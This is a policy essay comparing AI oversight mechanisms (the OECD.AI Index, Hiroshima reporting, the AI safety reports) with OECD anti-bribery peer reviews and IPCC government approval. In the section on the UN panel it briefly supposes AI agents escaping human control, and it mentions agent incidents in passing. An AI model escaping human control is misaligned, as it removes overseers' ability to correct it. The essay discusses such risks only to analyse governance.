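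In 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI. The OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* describes the result as an "integrated partnership" under the Global Partnership's name. The merger brought countries such as India into the OECD's AI work without making them OECD members. These countries pay nothing towards Part I, because the 38 members' shares add up to 100%. Any money they provide has to come through another channel.

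### Tracking governments' AI policies

The OECD first tracked how governments were implementing the recommendations to them in its AI Principles by collecting descriptions of what they were doing. For its first implementation report, it used a database of national AI strategies that it shares with the European Commission, and expert discussions held between February 2020 and April 2021. According to Digital Watch's *OECD issues report on state of implementation of AI principles*, countries were at different stages, and some had given oversight of AI to an existing ministry while others had created a new body. A later report, covered in ComplexDiscovery's *OECD Finds Countries Making Progress Implementing AI Principles, But Challenges Remain*, updated the findings four years after the Principles.

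Such reports help officials learn how other countries organise AI policy. But a database entry shows only that a government announced a strategy, not that it spent any of the money it promised.

In February 2026, the OECD added a quantitative tool, the OECD.AI Index, which it describes as a way to measure national AI capabilities and track progress in implementing the Recommendation (OECD, 2026). The Index has five components, one for each recommendation to governments, from research funding to international co-operation.

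The OECD combines 28 indicators, according to its technical paper (OECD, 2026). Staff first make the data comparable and estimate any missing values. They then convert each indicator to a common scale, weight it and combine the results.

The choice of weights and formula can change which country ranks higher. Suppose an index has two components, research and governance, each scored from 0 to 1. Country A scores 0.9 on research and 0.1 on governance, and Country B scores 0.5 on both. With equal weights and an ordinary average, both countries get 0.5. If research counts for 70%, Country A gets 0.66 and Country B still gets 0.5. But if the index multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, Country A drops to 0.3 while Country B stays at 0.5, because Country A's strong research no longer makes up for its weak governance.

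Both methods are valid, but they suit different purposes. A minister who wants to attract AI companies might prefer the average, while someone worried about unsafe AI would have good reason to prefer the second formula.

The OECD says on its *AI Index* page that the Index is not a country ranking or an absolute measure of implementation, and that year-to-year changes should be interpreted with care. The Index covers only OECD members so far. The OECD presents it as support for the ongoing monitoring of the Recommendation, and Secretary-General Mathias Cormann promoted it as a benchmarking tool for governments at the summit in India, according to Digital Watch.

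Member governments have seats on the OECD's working party on AI governance, where staff presented the Index's methodology and results five times. A government that did badly on an indicator could have argued against it there, though there is no evidence that any did. In an early plan, the OECD's *AI Index* project promised a "government-endorsed methodology". The final paper names the committees that discussed it and carries a notice that its opinions are not necessarily official views.

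Under the early plan, the Index would also inform the 2024 review of the Principles, but the OECD published the Index almost two years after that review.

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a private donor, supported the work and had experts in the group that developed the Index. The foundation has no country score to protect, which limits the conflict of interest. The greater risk is that it could lose interest. The Index needs new data every year, so the OECD would then have to find another donor or use its own budget.

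The Index is of little use for frontier developers because it leaves out the five principles for AI actors, including robustness and accountability. A country could therefore score very well even if its largest developer released models without testing them.

### How governments examine each other's bribery laws

The OECD's members have agreed to much closer scrutiny on foreign bribery. Under the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, which the United Kingdom ratified in 1998, countries must make it a crime for their companies and citizens to bribe foreign officials for business. Article 12 also obliges them to cooperate in "a programme of systematic follow-up". The Working Group on Bribery, which includes every party to the Convention, runs this programme as a peer review, in which states examine each other's conduct under agreed rules.

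The reviews have become more demanding over time. In a description of the process, the OECD (2024) divides them into four phases:

- Phase 1 asks whether a country's laws meet the standard of the Convention.
- Phase 2 asks whether the country has the police, prosecutors and procedures to apply those laws.
- Phase 3 follows up on the weaknesses from Phase 2 and looks at enforcement.
- Phase 4 concentrates on enforcement and on recommendations that the country still hasn't carried out.

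A government could pass Phase 1 with a well-written law that nobody used. The Hiroshima framework has hardly gone beyond an equivalent phase, since companies mostly describe their policies.

The OECD (2023) sets out the current procedure in its Phase 4 monitoring guide:

1. The Working Group chooses two countries as lead examiners. If possible, one has a legal system similar to that of the country under review.
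2. Each lead examiner normally appoints two experts. At least one should be a law enforcement official with experience of corruption cases.
3. The country answers a standard questionnaire and extra questions written specially for it.
4. The experts and Secretariat staff visit the country for two to four days.
5. They write a draft report with recommendations, and the country comments on it.
6. The whole Working Group discusses the draft in three readings and adopts a final version, which the OECD publishes.

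Over a full cycle, each country examines two others and is examined by two. A French prosecutor who questions British officials therefore knows that foreign prosecutors will question her colleagues too, which gives her a reason to be fair and perhaps also to be gentle.

During the visit, the government must make available every official the examiners ask to meet. The examiners also hear from companies, lawyers and civil society groups. Government representatives may sit in on those meetings but should not intervene. This gives critics some protection, although an anti-corruption campaigner may still speak less freely with an official in the room. By comparing what different people tell them, the examiners can learn things that no questionnaire would reveal, for example when a ministry says it works closely with the police but the police say they have not heard from it in a year.

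A country does not have to disclose information that its own laws protect, so examiners may be unable to see the file of an ongoing investigation. The Working Group's discussions are confidential, and the published report leaves out confidential information.

The Working Group adopts reports by "consensus minus one", an unusual rule for an organisation that works by consensus. The country under review can insist that the report fully reflect its views, but it cannot veto the report. Every other country still has to agree, so one close ally could in principle hold up a harsh recommendation.

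The costs are modest and the participants share them. Lead examiners pay for their own experts' travel, the country under review pays to answer the questions and host the visit, and the OECD pays for its staff's travel. A country that cancels a visit without good reason is expected to reimburse the others.

Within 24 months of the report, the country must explain in writing what it has done about every recommendation. The Working Group then judges each one "implemented", "partially implemented" or "not implemented". If a country keeps failing, the Working Group can escalate in many ways, including these:

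- demand a progress report at every meeting
- write to the responsible ministers or send a high-level delegation to meet them
- issue a public statement
- warn that other businesses may need to take more care when dealing with companies from that country
- suspend the country's move to the next phase of reviews

The Working Group cannot fine a government, but the warning to businesses could lead that country's companies to lose contracts.

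The differences between the two schemes are considerable:

| | Tracking of AI policies | Anti-bribery reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Non-binding Recommendation | Treaty |
| Who provides information | Governments, public data sources and experts | The government, examiners' interviews, Secretariat research and written submissions |
| Who checks | Mainly Secretariat staff and experts | Two other countries, with the Secretariat |
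| On-site visits | Not part of the Index | Yes, normally two to four days |
| What follows from poor results | No penalty | Extra reports, visits and public warnings |
| Who decides on publication | The OECD, after discussion with members | All parties except the country under review |

Governments gave the OECD's Working Group on Bribery a treaty and rules for using it, but they have given the OECD no comparable powers under the AI Principles. The OECD runs both schemes, so a lack of experience alone does not explain the weakness of its AI policy tracking.

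### The British case

The most famous test of the reviews concerned the British arms company BAE Systems and Al Yamamah, a contract with the Saudi government. In December 2006, the British authorities ended an investigation into alleged bribery over the contract. MLex's *UK Bribery Act a qualified success in first decade* describes the official justification as "public interest".

This decision raised a direct question under Article 5 of the Convention, which prohibits countries from considering their national economic interest or relations with another state when they investigate and prosecute foreign bribery. An arms contract with an important ally affects both.

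The Working Group was already dissatisfied with British law. The OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008), the Working Group's report on the later special review, recounts that in December 1999 the group expressed "serious concerns" about the country's bribery laws and urged new legislation. The United Kingdom amended its law in 2001, but the Working Group still wanted a comprehensive statute and asked for one again in 2002 and 2005. Transparency International's *OECD report deplores UK anti-bribery record* (2008) notes that the government had first promised a foreign bribery law in June 2000.

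The Working Group reacted quickly to the end of the BAE investigation, issuing a critical press release in January 2007. In March the OECD (2007) announced that the group would conduct a further examination, outside the normal schedule. The anti-corruption organization Transparency International attributes the review partly to years of British inaction, but adds that the other countries were "particularly incensed" by the BAE decision.

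Canada and France led the examination. Each sent three experts and the OECD added four staff members, making a team of ten for one country. The team met officials, businesses and civil society groups in London from 1 to 3 April 2008. They examined how officials had gathered information for the BAE decision, whether anyone outside the prosecution service had argued for ending such cases on economic grounds, and whether the government had considered alternatives.

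In its report adopted on 16 October 2008, the Working Group said it was "disappointed and seriously concerned" about the United Kingdom's failure to fix the law (OECD, 2008). In the ten years since ratification, the United Kingdom had not successfully prosecuted any company for foreign bribery, and it had convicted its first individual only the month before the report.

The group also asked for quarterly written reports on the progress of legislation and reserved the right to return. It warned that the uncertainty over British law might lead commercial partners and development banks to check British companies more carefully. Ministers had been promising a new law for eight years, and the prospect of losing business may have worried them more than another recommendation to pass it.

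The Law Commission, an independent body that proposes legal reforms in England and Wales, published a draft bribery bill in November 2008. The government presented its own draft in March 2009. The Bribery Act became law in April 2010, 18 months after the Working Group's report, and came into force on 1 July 2011.

Section 7 was the most important change for companies. The Ministry of Justice's *Bribery Act 2010* (2018) explains that prosecutors previously had to prove fault at the top of a company. Under section 7, a company is guilty if someone working on its behalf pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company can show it had "adequate" procedures to prevent bribery. In court, a prosecutor can now ask whether anyone followed the company's written procedures.

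### Did the review cause the new law?

The sources disagree on how much credit the Working Group deserves. Solicitors Journal's *Bribery Act 2010* calls international criticism, largely over the BAE case, "the major catalyst" for the Act. The Ministry of Justice describes the Act as the product of a "considered reform process" dating back to a 1998 Law Commission report. Its account of the Act's origins does not mention BAE.

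The Ministry has a reasonable point, since Britain might well have passed a new law without the special review. The government published a draft bill on corruption in 2003, but it failed to win broad support in Parliament, partly because nobody could agree on how to define bribery. The Law Commission then had to start again, and it published a consultation paper in October 2007, six months before the examiners came to London.

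But governments leave many Law Commission proposals unused, and ministers had an incentive to describe a reform as their own idea. Even the Ministry acknowledges that the Working Group had raised critical questions from 2002, especially about company liability, and that the OECD was among those that had challenged the old rule on corporate fault, a criticism Section 7 addresses. Most likely, British lawyers supplied most of the content, while the Working Group made further delay embarrassing and potentially expensive.

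The reviews were slow, however. More than ten years passed between the first "serious concerns" and the Bribery Act. In the case that caused the outcry, the Working Group could examine the decision to drop the BAE investigation, but it could not order British prosecutors to reopen it. National authorities obtained BAE's settlement payments in 2010, which *The United Kingdom Bribery Act 2010*, a legal study, gives as $400 million in the United States and £30 million in the United Kingdom.

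### Whether the reviews reduce bribery

A country can improve its bribery laws without reducing bribery. Researchers can count new laws and prosecutions, but bribes are harder to count because the people who pay them try to hide them. If prosecutions rise after a review, companies may be paying more bribes or police may be catching more of them, while a fall may mean that companies have become more honest or that prosecutors have lost interest.

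A fair comparison is also hard to find because every party to the Convention has to undergo the reviews. Researchers could compare parties with countries outside the Convention, but a government that chooses to join may already care more about corruption. Comparing a country before and after its review has a similar problem, because a scandal such as the BAE case can lead to both the review and the reform.

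*Peer review and compliance with international anticorruption norms*, a study of the Working Group, finds that peer reviews can raise compliance even though they usually cannot punish a state that ignores them, but that political will is crucial. This fits the British case, where the Working Group made much the same recommendation for years and the government acted only after inaction had become more politically damaging.

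Enforcement remained patchy after the reform. MLex reports that there were relatively few criminal prosecutions in the Bribery Act's first ten years, although the law helped force companies to pay large sums. Earlier, from 2009 to 2011, five of the nine corporate cases covered in *The United Kingdom Bribery Act 2010* ended in civil rather than criminal sanctions, in recognition of the companies' disclosure and cooperation. Prosecutions of individuals were much rarer than corporate cases.

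These figures show why the Working Group kept reviewing the United Kingdom after 2010. A single review would have ended with the new law, without checking whether anyone used it. The Working Group adopted another report in March 2012, less than a year after the Act took effect (OECD, 2012). The figures don't show that the Act failed, because Section 7 was meant to encourage companies to prevent bribery, and a bribe that a company prevents never reaches a court.

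### Could companies face the same kind of review?

The bribery reviews have a binding duty, independent examiners, visits and regular follow-up, all of which the Hiroshima framework lacks. Using them as a model for checking frontier developers would be difficult, however, because companies cannot be parties to treaties.

The bribery reviews examine governments, not companies. The Canadian and French experts assessed whether the British government was adequately policing companies like BAE. The Working Group did not audit BAE's accounts, and BAE was never a party to the Convention. The equivalent for AI would be a treaty under which governments promise to supervise their frontier developers and let other governments review that supervision.

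If the G7 countries signed such a treaty, experts from Japan and France, for example, could examine the United States. They could ask which officials see the results of dangerous-capability tests, whether any of those officials can repeat a test, and what happened the last time a developer broke its own safety framework. They could also meet developers, outside evaluators and former employees, and compare the answers. The American government could add its objections to the report but could not block it.

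Such a report would be far more useful than the OECD.AI Index for judging whether a country oversees its developers. It would reveal much less about the developers themselves. The examiners might report that nobody had checked a company's claims about biological weapons, but this would not show whether the claims were true. If American law treated the test results as trade secrets, a rule like the one in the bribery reviews would let officials withhold them.

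Reciprocity would also be weaker. Almost every country has companies that could bribe a foreign official, so each government can benefit from policing the others but has something to fear from its own review. Only a few countries have frontier developers. An examiner from a country without one has less reason to be lenient, but also less experience supervising such companies. The United States would face more scrutiny than any other country and might see little reason to sign, and a treaty without it would leave out most of the leading developers.

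Alternatively, the OECD could review companies directly, by contract. It could let a developer use the Hiroshima brand only if the developer accepted a visit every year, answered follow-up questions and gave up any veto over the findings. The reviewers could mark each promise in the developer's last report as kept, partly kept or broken. This would not need a treaty. METR's team at Anthropic already has much wider access than anti-bribery examiners get in a four-day visit, although Anthropic chose METR and set the terms.

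Rival developers would make poor examiners, however, because an OpenAI engineer could gain a great deal commercially from seeing how Google trains its models. A French official who learns how British prosecutors work gains no such advantage. Experts from government testing institutes or independent nonprofits would be a better choice. They would need funding, though, and developers who paid them directly could reward a friendly examiner with more work.

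A company can also leave a voluntary scheme much more easily than a state can abandon a treaty. After a bad review, the United Kingdom remained a party to the Convention and had to send quarterly reports. A developer that received a similar review could drop the Hiroshima brand and stop answering. To discourage this, reviewers could follow the example of the Working Group's warning to commercial partners. They could publish the developer's refusal and advise banks, hospitals and governments to ask for more evidence before buying its models. This would work better if public buyers agreed in advance to follow the advice.

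Even a compulsory review would need a faster schedule. The OECD planned to complete the fourth phase of bribery reviews in five to seven years, but its calendar runs from 2016 to 2026. That pace is tolerable for criminal law, which changes slowly. A frontier developer given 24 months to respond to a recommendation about its latest model would probably replace that model several times before the response was due.

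## How agreement among states shapes what is published

Any member can normally block the OECD's most formal texts. The OECD can publish a harsh anti-bribery review over the objections of the country it examined, but only because governments agreed to that exception in advance. A common standard for what frontier developers must disclose would therefore need the consent of the governments of the countries where those developers are based.

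### Mutual agreement at the OECD

Under Article 6 of the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), each member has one vote, but decisions and recommendations need the "mutual agreement of all the Members". Iceland can therefore block a text as effectively as the United States can. Members may use a different rule in special cases, but only if they agree unanimously to do so.

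A member that dislikes a text can also abstain. The text then passes but applies only to the other members. This suits a government that doesn't want a rule for itself but doesn't mind if the others have it.

Suppose the OECD's 38 members are considering a binding Decision that would make frontier developers give national authorities the full results of their dangerous-capability tests. If the United States votes against it, the Decision fails. If the United States abstains, the Decision binds the other 37 countries but not the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are based. The other countries could still demand the results from companies that sell models there, as the EU does, but without American help. The Council rarely adopts binding Decisions and mostly makes Recommendations.

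A government seldom has to vote against a paragraph to get it changed. If delegates know that one country will object, they can soften the wording before the meeting, and outsiders see only the text that everyone accepted.

Article 11 of the OECD Convention gives the Secretariat some protection from individual governments by stating that its staff "shall neither seek nor receive instructions" from any member. But the members together appoint the Secretary-General and approve the budget every year. An OECD analyst can refuse an ambassador's demand to delete a paragraph, but she may still need approval to publish it from a committee that includes the ambassador's colleague.

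### Which OECD texts governments approve

Governments have the most control over texts that the Council adopts, such as the AI Principles. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opens by noting that the Council acted on a proposal from the Digital Policy Committee. Member governments therefore had two chances to change the wording, in the committee and again in the Council.

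Committees can also release reports, which create no duties for anyone. According to a note in one such paper (OECD, 2025), the Digital Policy Committee "approved and declassified" it in November 2025, and a second committee, on industry and innovation, did so by written procedure, that is, by correspondence instead of at a meeting. Until a committee declassifies a paper, it is an internal document for delegates, and a delegate who dislikes a passage about her country can ask for changes.

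The OECD's analyses of the Hiroshima reports are less official. The OECD lists *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito's 2025 study of 20 reports, as a working paper. Delegates may still have read a draft. According to the OECD, the series contains both policy papers and working papers, and committees sometimes declassify working papers too.

The blog posts are the least official of these publications. The OECD's November 2026 article on 31 reports names three authors and carries a disclaimer that the opinions are theirs alone and not necessarily those of the OECD, the Global Partnership or their member countries. *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the post about the 2025 study, has the same disclaimer. Its writers saw a "cultural shift" towards transparency in 20 voluntary reports, but no government had endorsed that conclusion.

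| Kind of text | Example | Who can stop or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Council Recommendation | AI Principles | Any member |
| Committee report | The paper declassified in November 2025 | Delegates on the committee |
| Working paper | Perset and Fialho Esposito's study | Managers in the Secretariat, and delegates if a committee reviews it |
| Blog post | The November 2026 article | The authors' managers and the site's editors |

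The entries for working papers and blog posts are partly inferred, because the disclaimers show whose opinions the texts contain but not who approved them for publication.

### How governments approve climate science

The best-known scientific reports that governments approve come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has 195 member countries. Volunteer scientists review published research and write long reports, such as the 2014 volume on reducing emissions, which has more than 1,400 pages. They also draft a summary for policymakers of about 30 pages, which is all that most ministers and journalists will read.

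Under the IPCC's procedures, governments "accept" the full report as a whole, without debating its sentences. They "approve" the summary line by line:

1. Governments comment in writing on a draft of the summary, and the authors revise it.
2. Delegates meet for about a week. Staff project each sentence onto a screen, and the chair asks whether anyone objects.
3. If a delegate objects, the authors explain the evidence and other delegates suggest new wording. Difficult passages go to smaller contact groups.
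4. The authors check the new wording against the full report and can reject a sentence that contradicts it.
5. The chair declares the sentence approved once nobody objects any longer.

If delegates cannot agree on a passage, the procedures allow governments to have their differing views recorded, but cutting the passage is usually easier. Because the authors can reject changes that contradict the full report, governments can remove a true finding much more easily than they can insert a false one.

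### The figures removed in Berlin

In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary on reducing emissions. The authors' draft contained charts that divided countries into four income groups and showed that recent growth in emissions had come largely from upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China.

The charts grouped countries by income, which was politically sensitive because the 1992 climate treaty had put the heaviest duties on a fixed list of developed countries. Governments were due to negotiate a new agreement in Paris the following year, and the income groups suggested another way of dividing those duties. Several emerging economies objected, and the delegates removed the charts.

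The data on each income group's emissions stayed in the full report and in the technical summary, a longer document that governments do not approve line by line. A minister who read only the approved summary would learn that global emissions had grown by 2.2% a year between 2000 and 2010, up from 1.3% a year over the previous three decades, but not which income groups accounted for most of the growth.

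In an open letter that month, Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote that delegates had also removed almost three quarters of the summary's text on that subject, sometimes because only one or two countries disliked an example. He did not accuse the delegates of misconduct, since they were protecting their governments' negotiating positions, as they were expected to.

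The authors disagreed about what had gone wrong. In the journal *Science* that July, David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi criticised the delegates for removing the country groupings, which they considered important for understanding emissions. In the same issue, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha replied that the choice of groups was itself political. The deleted data were accurate, but the authors could have chosen other accurate charts, such as emissions per person or all emissions since 1850, that would have made rich countries look worse.

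### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report resembles an IPCC report in its broad coverage of published research, but governments do not approve it. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for the series. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. Three bodies or people have different roles:

- The British government commissions the report, and the secretariat works inside its AI Security Institute, according to IISD, a research organisation that covers UN negotiations.
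- An Expert Advisory Panel, whose members governments and international organisations nominate, advises the chair.
- The chair has ultimate responsibility for the content.

According to a note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy. A panel member from Beijing or Paris can point out an error or ask for more evidence but cannot block a sentence. In the same report, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write that the independent experts, more than 100 of whom contributed, "collectively had full discretion" over the content.

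Twenty-nine countries nominated panel members for the 2026 edition, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN:

- in Europe: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom
- in Asia and the Pacific: Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Korea, New Zealand, the Philippines and Singapore
- in the Americas: Brazil, Canada, Chile and Mexico
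- in Africa and the Middle East: Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

The United States backed the previous edition of the report but declined to back this one, as Bengio confirmed when it came out in February 2026. It is the only G7 country that did not back it. Bengio's rules allowed the report to be published without American support. If they had required mutual agreement, American objections could have delayed the report or changed its findings, including that evidence for several risks had "grown substantially" and that risk management was "improving but insufficient".

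The remaining risk to the series' independence is that the British government could stop paying for it. There is no sign that British officials have used this power to influence the content, and Bengio's authority over the text as chair makes such pressure harder to apply quietly. But if a future government decided that the series no longer served its interests and withdrew the funding, Bengio would need another sponsor.

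### The UN's scientific panel

In September 2024, a UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue open to all countries. The General Assembly established both in August 2025. Fudan University's account of the panel's origins cites a UN count of 118 countries that had taken no part in any influential international process on AI governance.

The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that members serve in their personal capacity from February 2026 to February 2029. They include an American, Martha Palmer, and a Chinese member, Jian Wang, but neither represents a government.

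The General Assembly can decide by majority vote, so a single country could not block the appointments. According to the Associated Press, 117 countries voted for them and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. At the OECD, a single member's objection can stop a recommendation.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". The panel is supposed to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists. This is an advantage over diplomatic texts, from which negotiators often drop whatever they disagree about. If half the experts expect AI agents to escape human control and half do not, the panel can report the split, so governments learn that the question is open.

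The panel's mandate covers only non-military AI. Its members may not prescribe policies, and they assess existing research without any power to demand documents from a company. A frontier developer can therefore keep a failed safety test secret from the panel.

The panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, five months after its members took office. According to the UN's transcript of the launch, Bengio and his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, presented it ahead of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to IISD's summary, the panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Secretary-General António Guterres told governments that "we can no longer say we did not know" (UN, 2026).

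His claim goes too far if it means that governments have accepted the findings. They asked for the panel and most voted for its members, but they did not approve the report's wording. The Global Dialogue receives the panel's annual reports, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington, but governments can ignore them.

The two AI reports are also not fully independent, because Bengio led both. When they agree about a risk, their agreement is weaker evidence than if two separate groups of experts had reached the same conclusion. This is no reason to doubt either report.

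| | IPCC summary | International AI Safety Report | UN panel report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | IPCC officials, largely from government nominations | The chair and his team; governments nominate only the advisory panel | General Assembly, from a list of candidates |
| Who has the last word | Governments, within limits the authors set | The chair | The panel |
| Can one government stop a sentence? | In practice, yes | No | No |
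| Have governments accepted the findings? | Yes, formally | No | No |

### What changed in the Hiroshima principles

Political declarations have no underlying scientific report that authors could check changes against. Earlier drafts occasionally survive. An October 2023 version of the G7's *International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* appears to be one, because it still contains the half-finished edit "this AI technology these technologies". The G7 published the final principles on 30 October with the longer Hiroshima Code of Conduct, which uses the same 11 headings.

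| Subject | October draft | Final texts |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | "Data input controls and audits" | Data measures and protections, with no mention of audits |
| Dangerous capabilities | Safeguards on data that could give a model harmful capabilities | No such safeguards under the data action |
| Watermarks and similar means | Develop and deploy them | Do so "where technically feasible" |
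| Processes for managing risk | Should cover the whole life of a system | "Where feasible" |
| Human rights | No systems used to commit human rights violations or abuses | General ban on systems posing substantial risks to human rights |
| Monitoring | Promise to propose monitoring tools | Same promise |

For frontier developers, the second change is probably the most important. Under the draft, a company might have had to consider removing detailed virology papers from its training data, in case they taught a model how to make a virus more dangerous. The final text on data is mainly about quality, bias, privacy and intellectual property. The Code mentions biological weapons under its first action, but as a risk to evaluate, not as a reason to leave out data.

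The two versions show that the G7 softened the text, but not which government asked for each change or why. The European Commission had opened the draft principles to public comment on 13 October, so a company or researcher may have suggested some of the edits. "Where technically feasible" could also have been added for accuracy, since watermarks in text are easy to remove. Journalists learned about the negotiations mainly through leaks. Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023) relied on government circles, and a Reuters story carried by Rappler relied on a document Reuters had seen.

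The G7 ministers later limited the monitoring promise to organisations that commit to the Code "on a voluntary basis", a phrase missing from the promise in the October draft.

Governments could also agree because they left themselves free to act differently. They wrote in the draft that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to the principles. Schildkraut and Millar (2024), two lawyers at Arnold & Porter, therefore warned companies in *The Illusion of International Consensus* not to treat the Code as evidence of a common regulatory approach. The gap between the EU's AI Act and the narrower American state laws has since proved them right.

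### Who signed in Paris and New Delhi

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Vice-President JD Vance had warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security.

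If these statements reflect their real reasons, the Americans thought the declaration asked for too much and the British thought it contained too little. A weaker text might have satisfied the Americans, but it would have given the British even more to object to, so negotiators cannot always gain signatures by cutting commitments.

A year later, more than 80 countries, this time including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, endorsed a declaration at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. AFP reported that the text highlighted voluntary initiatives and made no concrete commitments. It had nothing comparable to the Seoul thresholds for stopping development, no deadline for governments and no reporting duty for frontier developers.

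The declaration also left out the bluntest warning from Bletchley Park in 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Fear that the United States would refuse to sign may explain the omission. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. But the declaration may simply have reflected the priorities of India, which had chosen economic development as a main theme, and of many poorer countries, which cared more about access to AI than about frontier risks.

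The G7 has moved in a similar direction. At their 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the leaders issued *AI for Prosperity*, a statement mainly about helping governments and small businesses use AI. They imposed no new duties on frontier developers and gave the OECD no power to check Hiroshima reports. CAIDP points out that the Italian, Canadian and French presidencies all reaffirmed and extended the Hiroshima process. Because its questionnaire is voluntary, governments that do not want a compulsory one can easily reaffirm it.

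### Does consensus mean the lowest common denominator?

Critics of consensus argue that it reduces every text to what the most reluctant country will accept. The Berlin cuts fit this description well, especially the examples that Stavins believed one or two countries had removed. So does the New Delhi declaration, which contained no concrete demands and gained American support.

But the Berlin summary also contains findings that several governments would have preferred to leave out. Saudi Arabia and the other oil exporters approved the statement that the world would have to emit 40% to 70% less greenhouse gas in 2050 than in 2010 to be likely to keep warming below 2°C. If the most reluctant country had controlled the text, this statement would have been cut too. It survived partly because the authors could point to hundreds of scenarios in the full report, and because a delegate who wanted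 to delete such a central result would have had to justify the deletion in front of the other delegates.

This suggests that consensus does less damage when negotiators start from a detailed scientific text they cannot rewrite. G7 diplomats had no such text in 2023, so nobody could cite one to show that removing "audits" was a misrepresentation.

Defenders of approval also argue that it commits governments to the findings. A government that has spent a week arguing over a sentence and then agreed to it will find it awkward to dismiss the sentence as alarmist soon afterward. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the 2014 climate report, and Jan Minx defended government involvement in the same issue of *Science*.

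Approving a report commits governments to it, but only weakly. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. The American government immediately said that its acceptance did not imply endorsement of the specific findings. At the UN climate conference that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and would agree only to "note" it. Because they had approved the summary, other governments could accuse them of inconsistency.

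An American official can dismiss the *International AI Safety Report 2026* without contradicting anything her government has signed. But no government could remove a chart from it, as governments can when they approve a report line by line. If governments don't know how dangerous frontier models are, they need an independent report as soon as possible. If they already know and refuse to admit it, line-by-line approval might be worth the delay and the lost charts.

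Another argument against copying the IPCC is that its process is slow. Its full assessments take five to seven years, and a line-by-line session needs a finished draft and months of preparation. The UN panel produced its preliminary report in five months. If delegates had started negotiating a summary on AI agents in early 2025, the approved version would have missed every agent incident of 2026.

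### Deleted text and text that nobody wrote

The removal of the climate charts is unusually well documented. Outsiders can compare the authors' draft with the approved summary and find the data in the full report, and several authors who attended the negotiation have described it. There is less evidence about the Hiroshima principles. Readers can compare two texts to see what was removed, but there is no account of who made the changes.

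Self-censorship is much harder to show, since an author who expects an objection to a sentence may never write it. The OECD's publications on the Hiroshima reports are a possible example. The disclaimer in *G7 AI transparency reporting* left OECD staff free to be harsher, but they describe the practices of "larger technology firms" and "consumer-facing companies" without naming any company whose answers were poor. They also write that transparency "should not become a competitive ranking exercise", which is what the participating companies wanted.

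OECD staff may have avoided criticizing individual companies because the companies' home governments fund the OECD. They may also have had more innocent reasons. A company singled out for criticism might not report again, and staff may have thought, soundly, that 20 self-written reports were too little evidence for judging individual companies. Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart without a draft from which a manager deleted a company's name.

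Scientists can also be cautious without any government asking them to be. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists had tended to underestimate some changes, partly because scientific norms such as restraint and scepticism make a dramatic claim more embarrassing to get wrong than a mild one. The same norms could explain mild wording in an AI report.

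METR and Redwood Research admitted that worries about future access had influenced how they wrote about OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. No government had a vote on that report, so removing governments from the approval process does not by itself free authors to write what they think.

Publishing drafts would help outsiders judge how governments influence a report. The IPCC releases its earlier drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies once a report is finished. The OECD does not routinely do this for its AI papers, and delegates read committee documents on an internal network. If the OECD published the comments on its next Hiroshima analysis, readers could see whether a government had asked in writing for a criticism to be removed, although some delegates would probably start making such requests by telephone.
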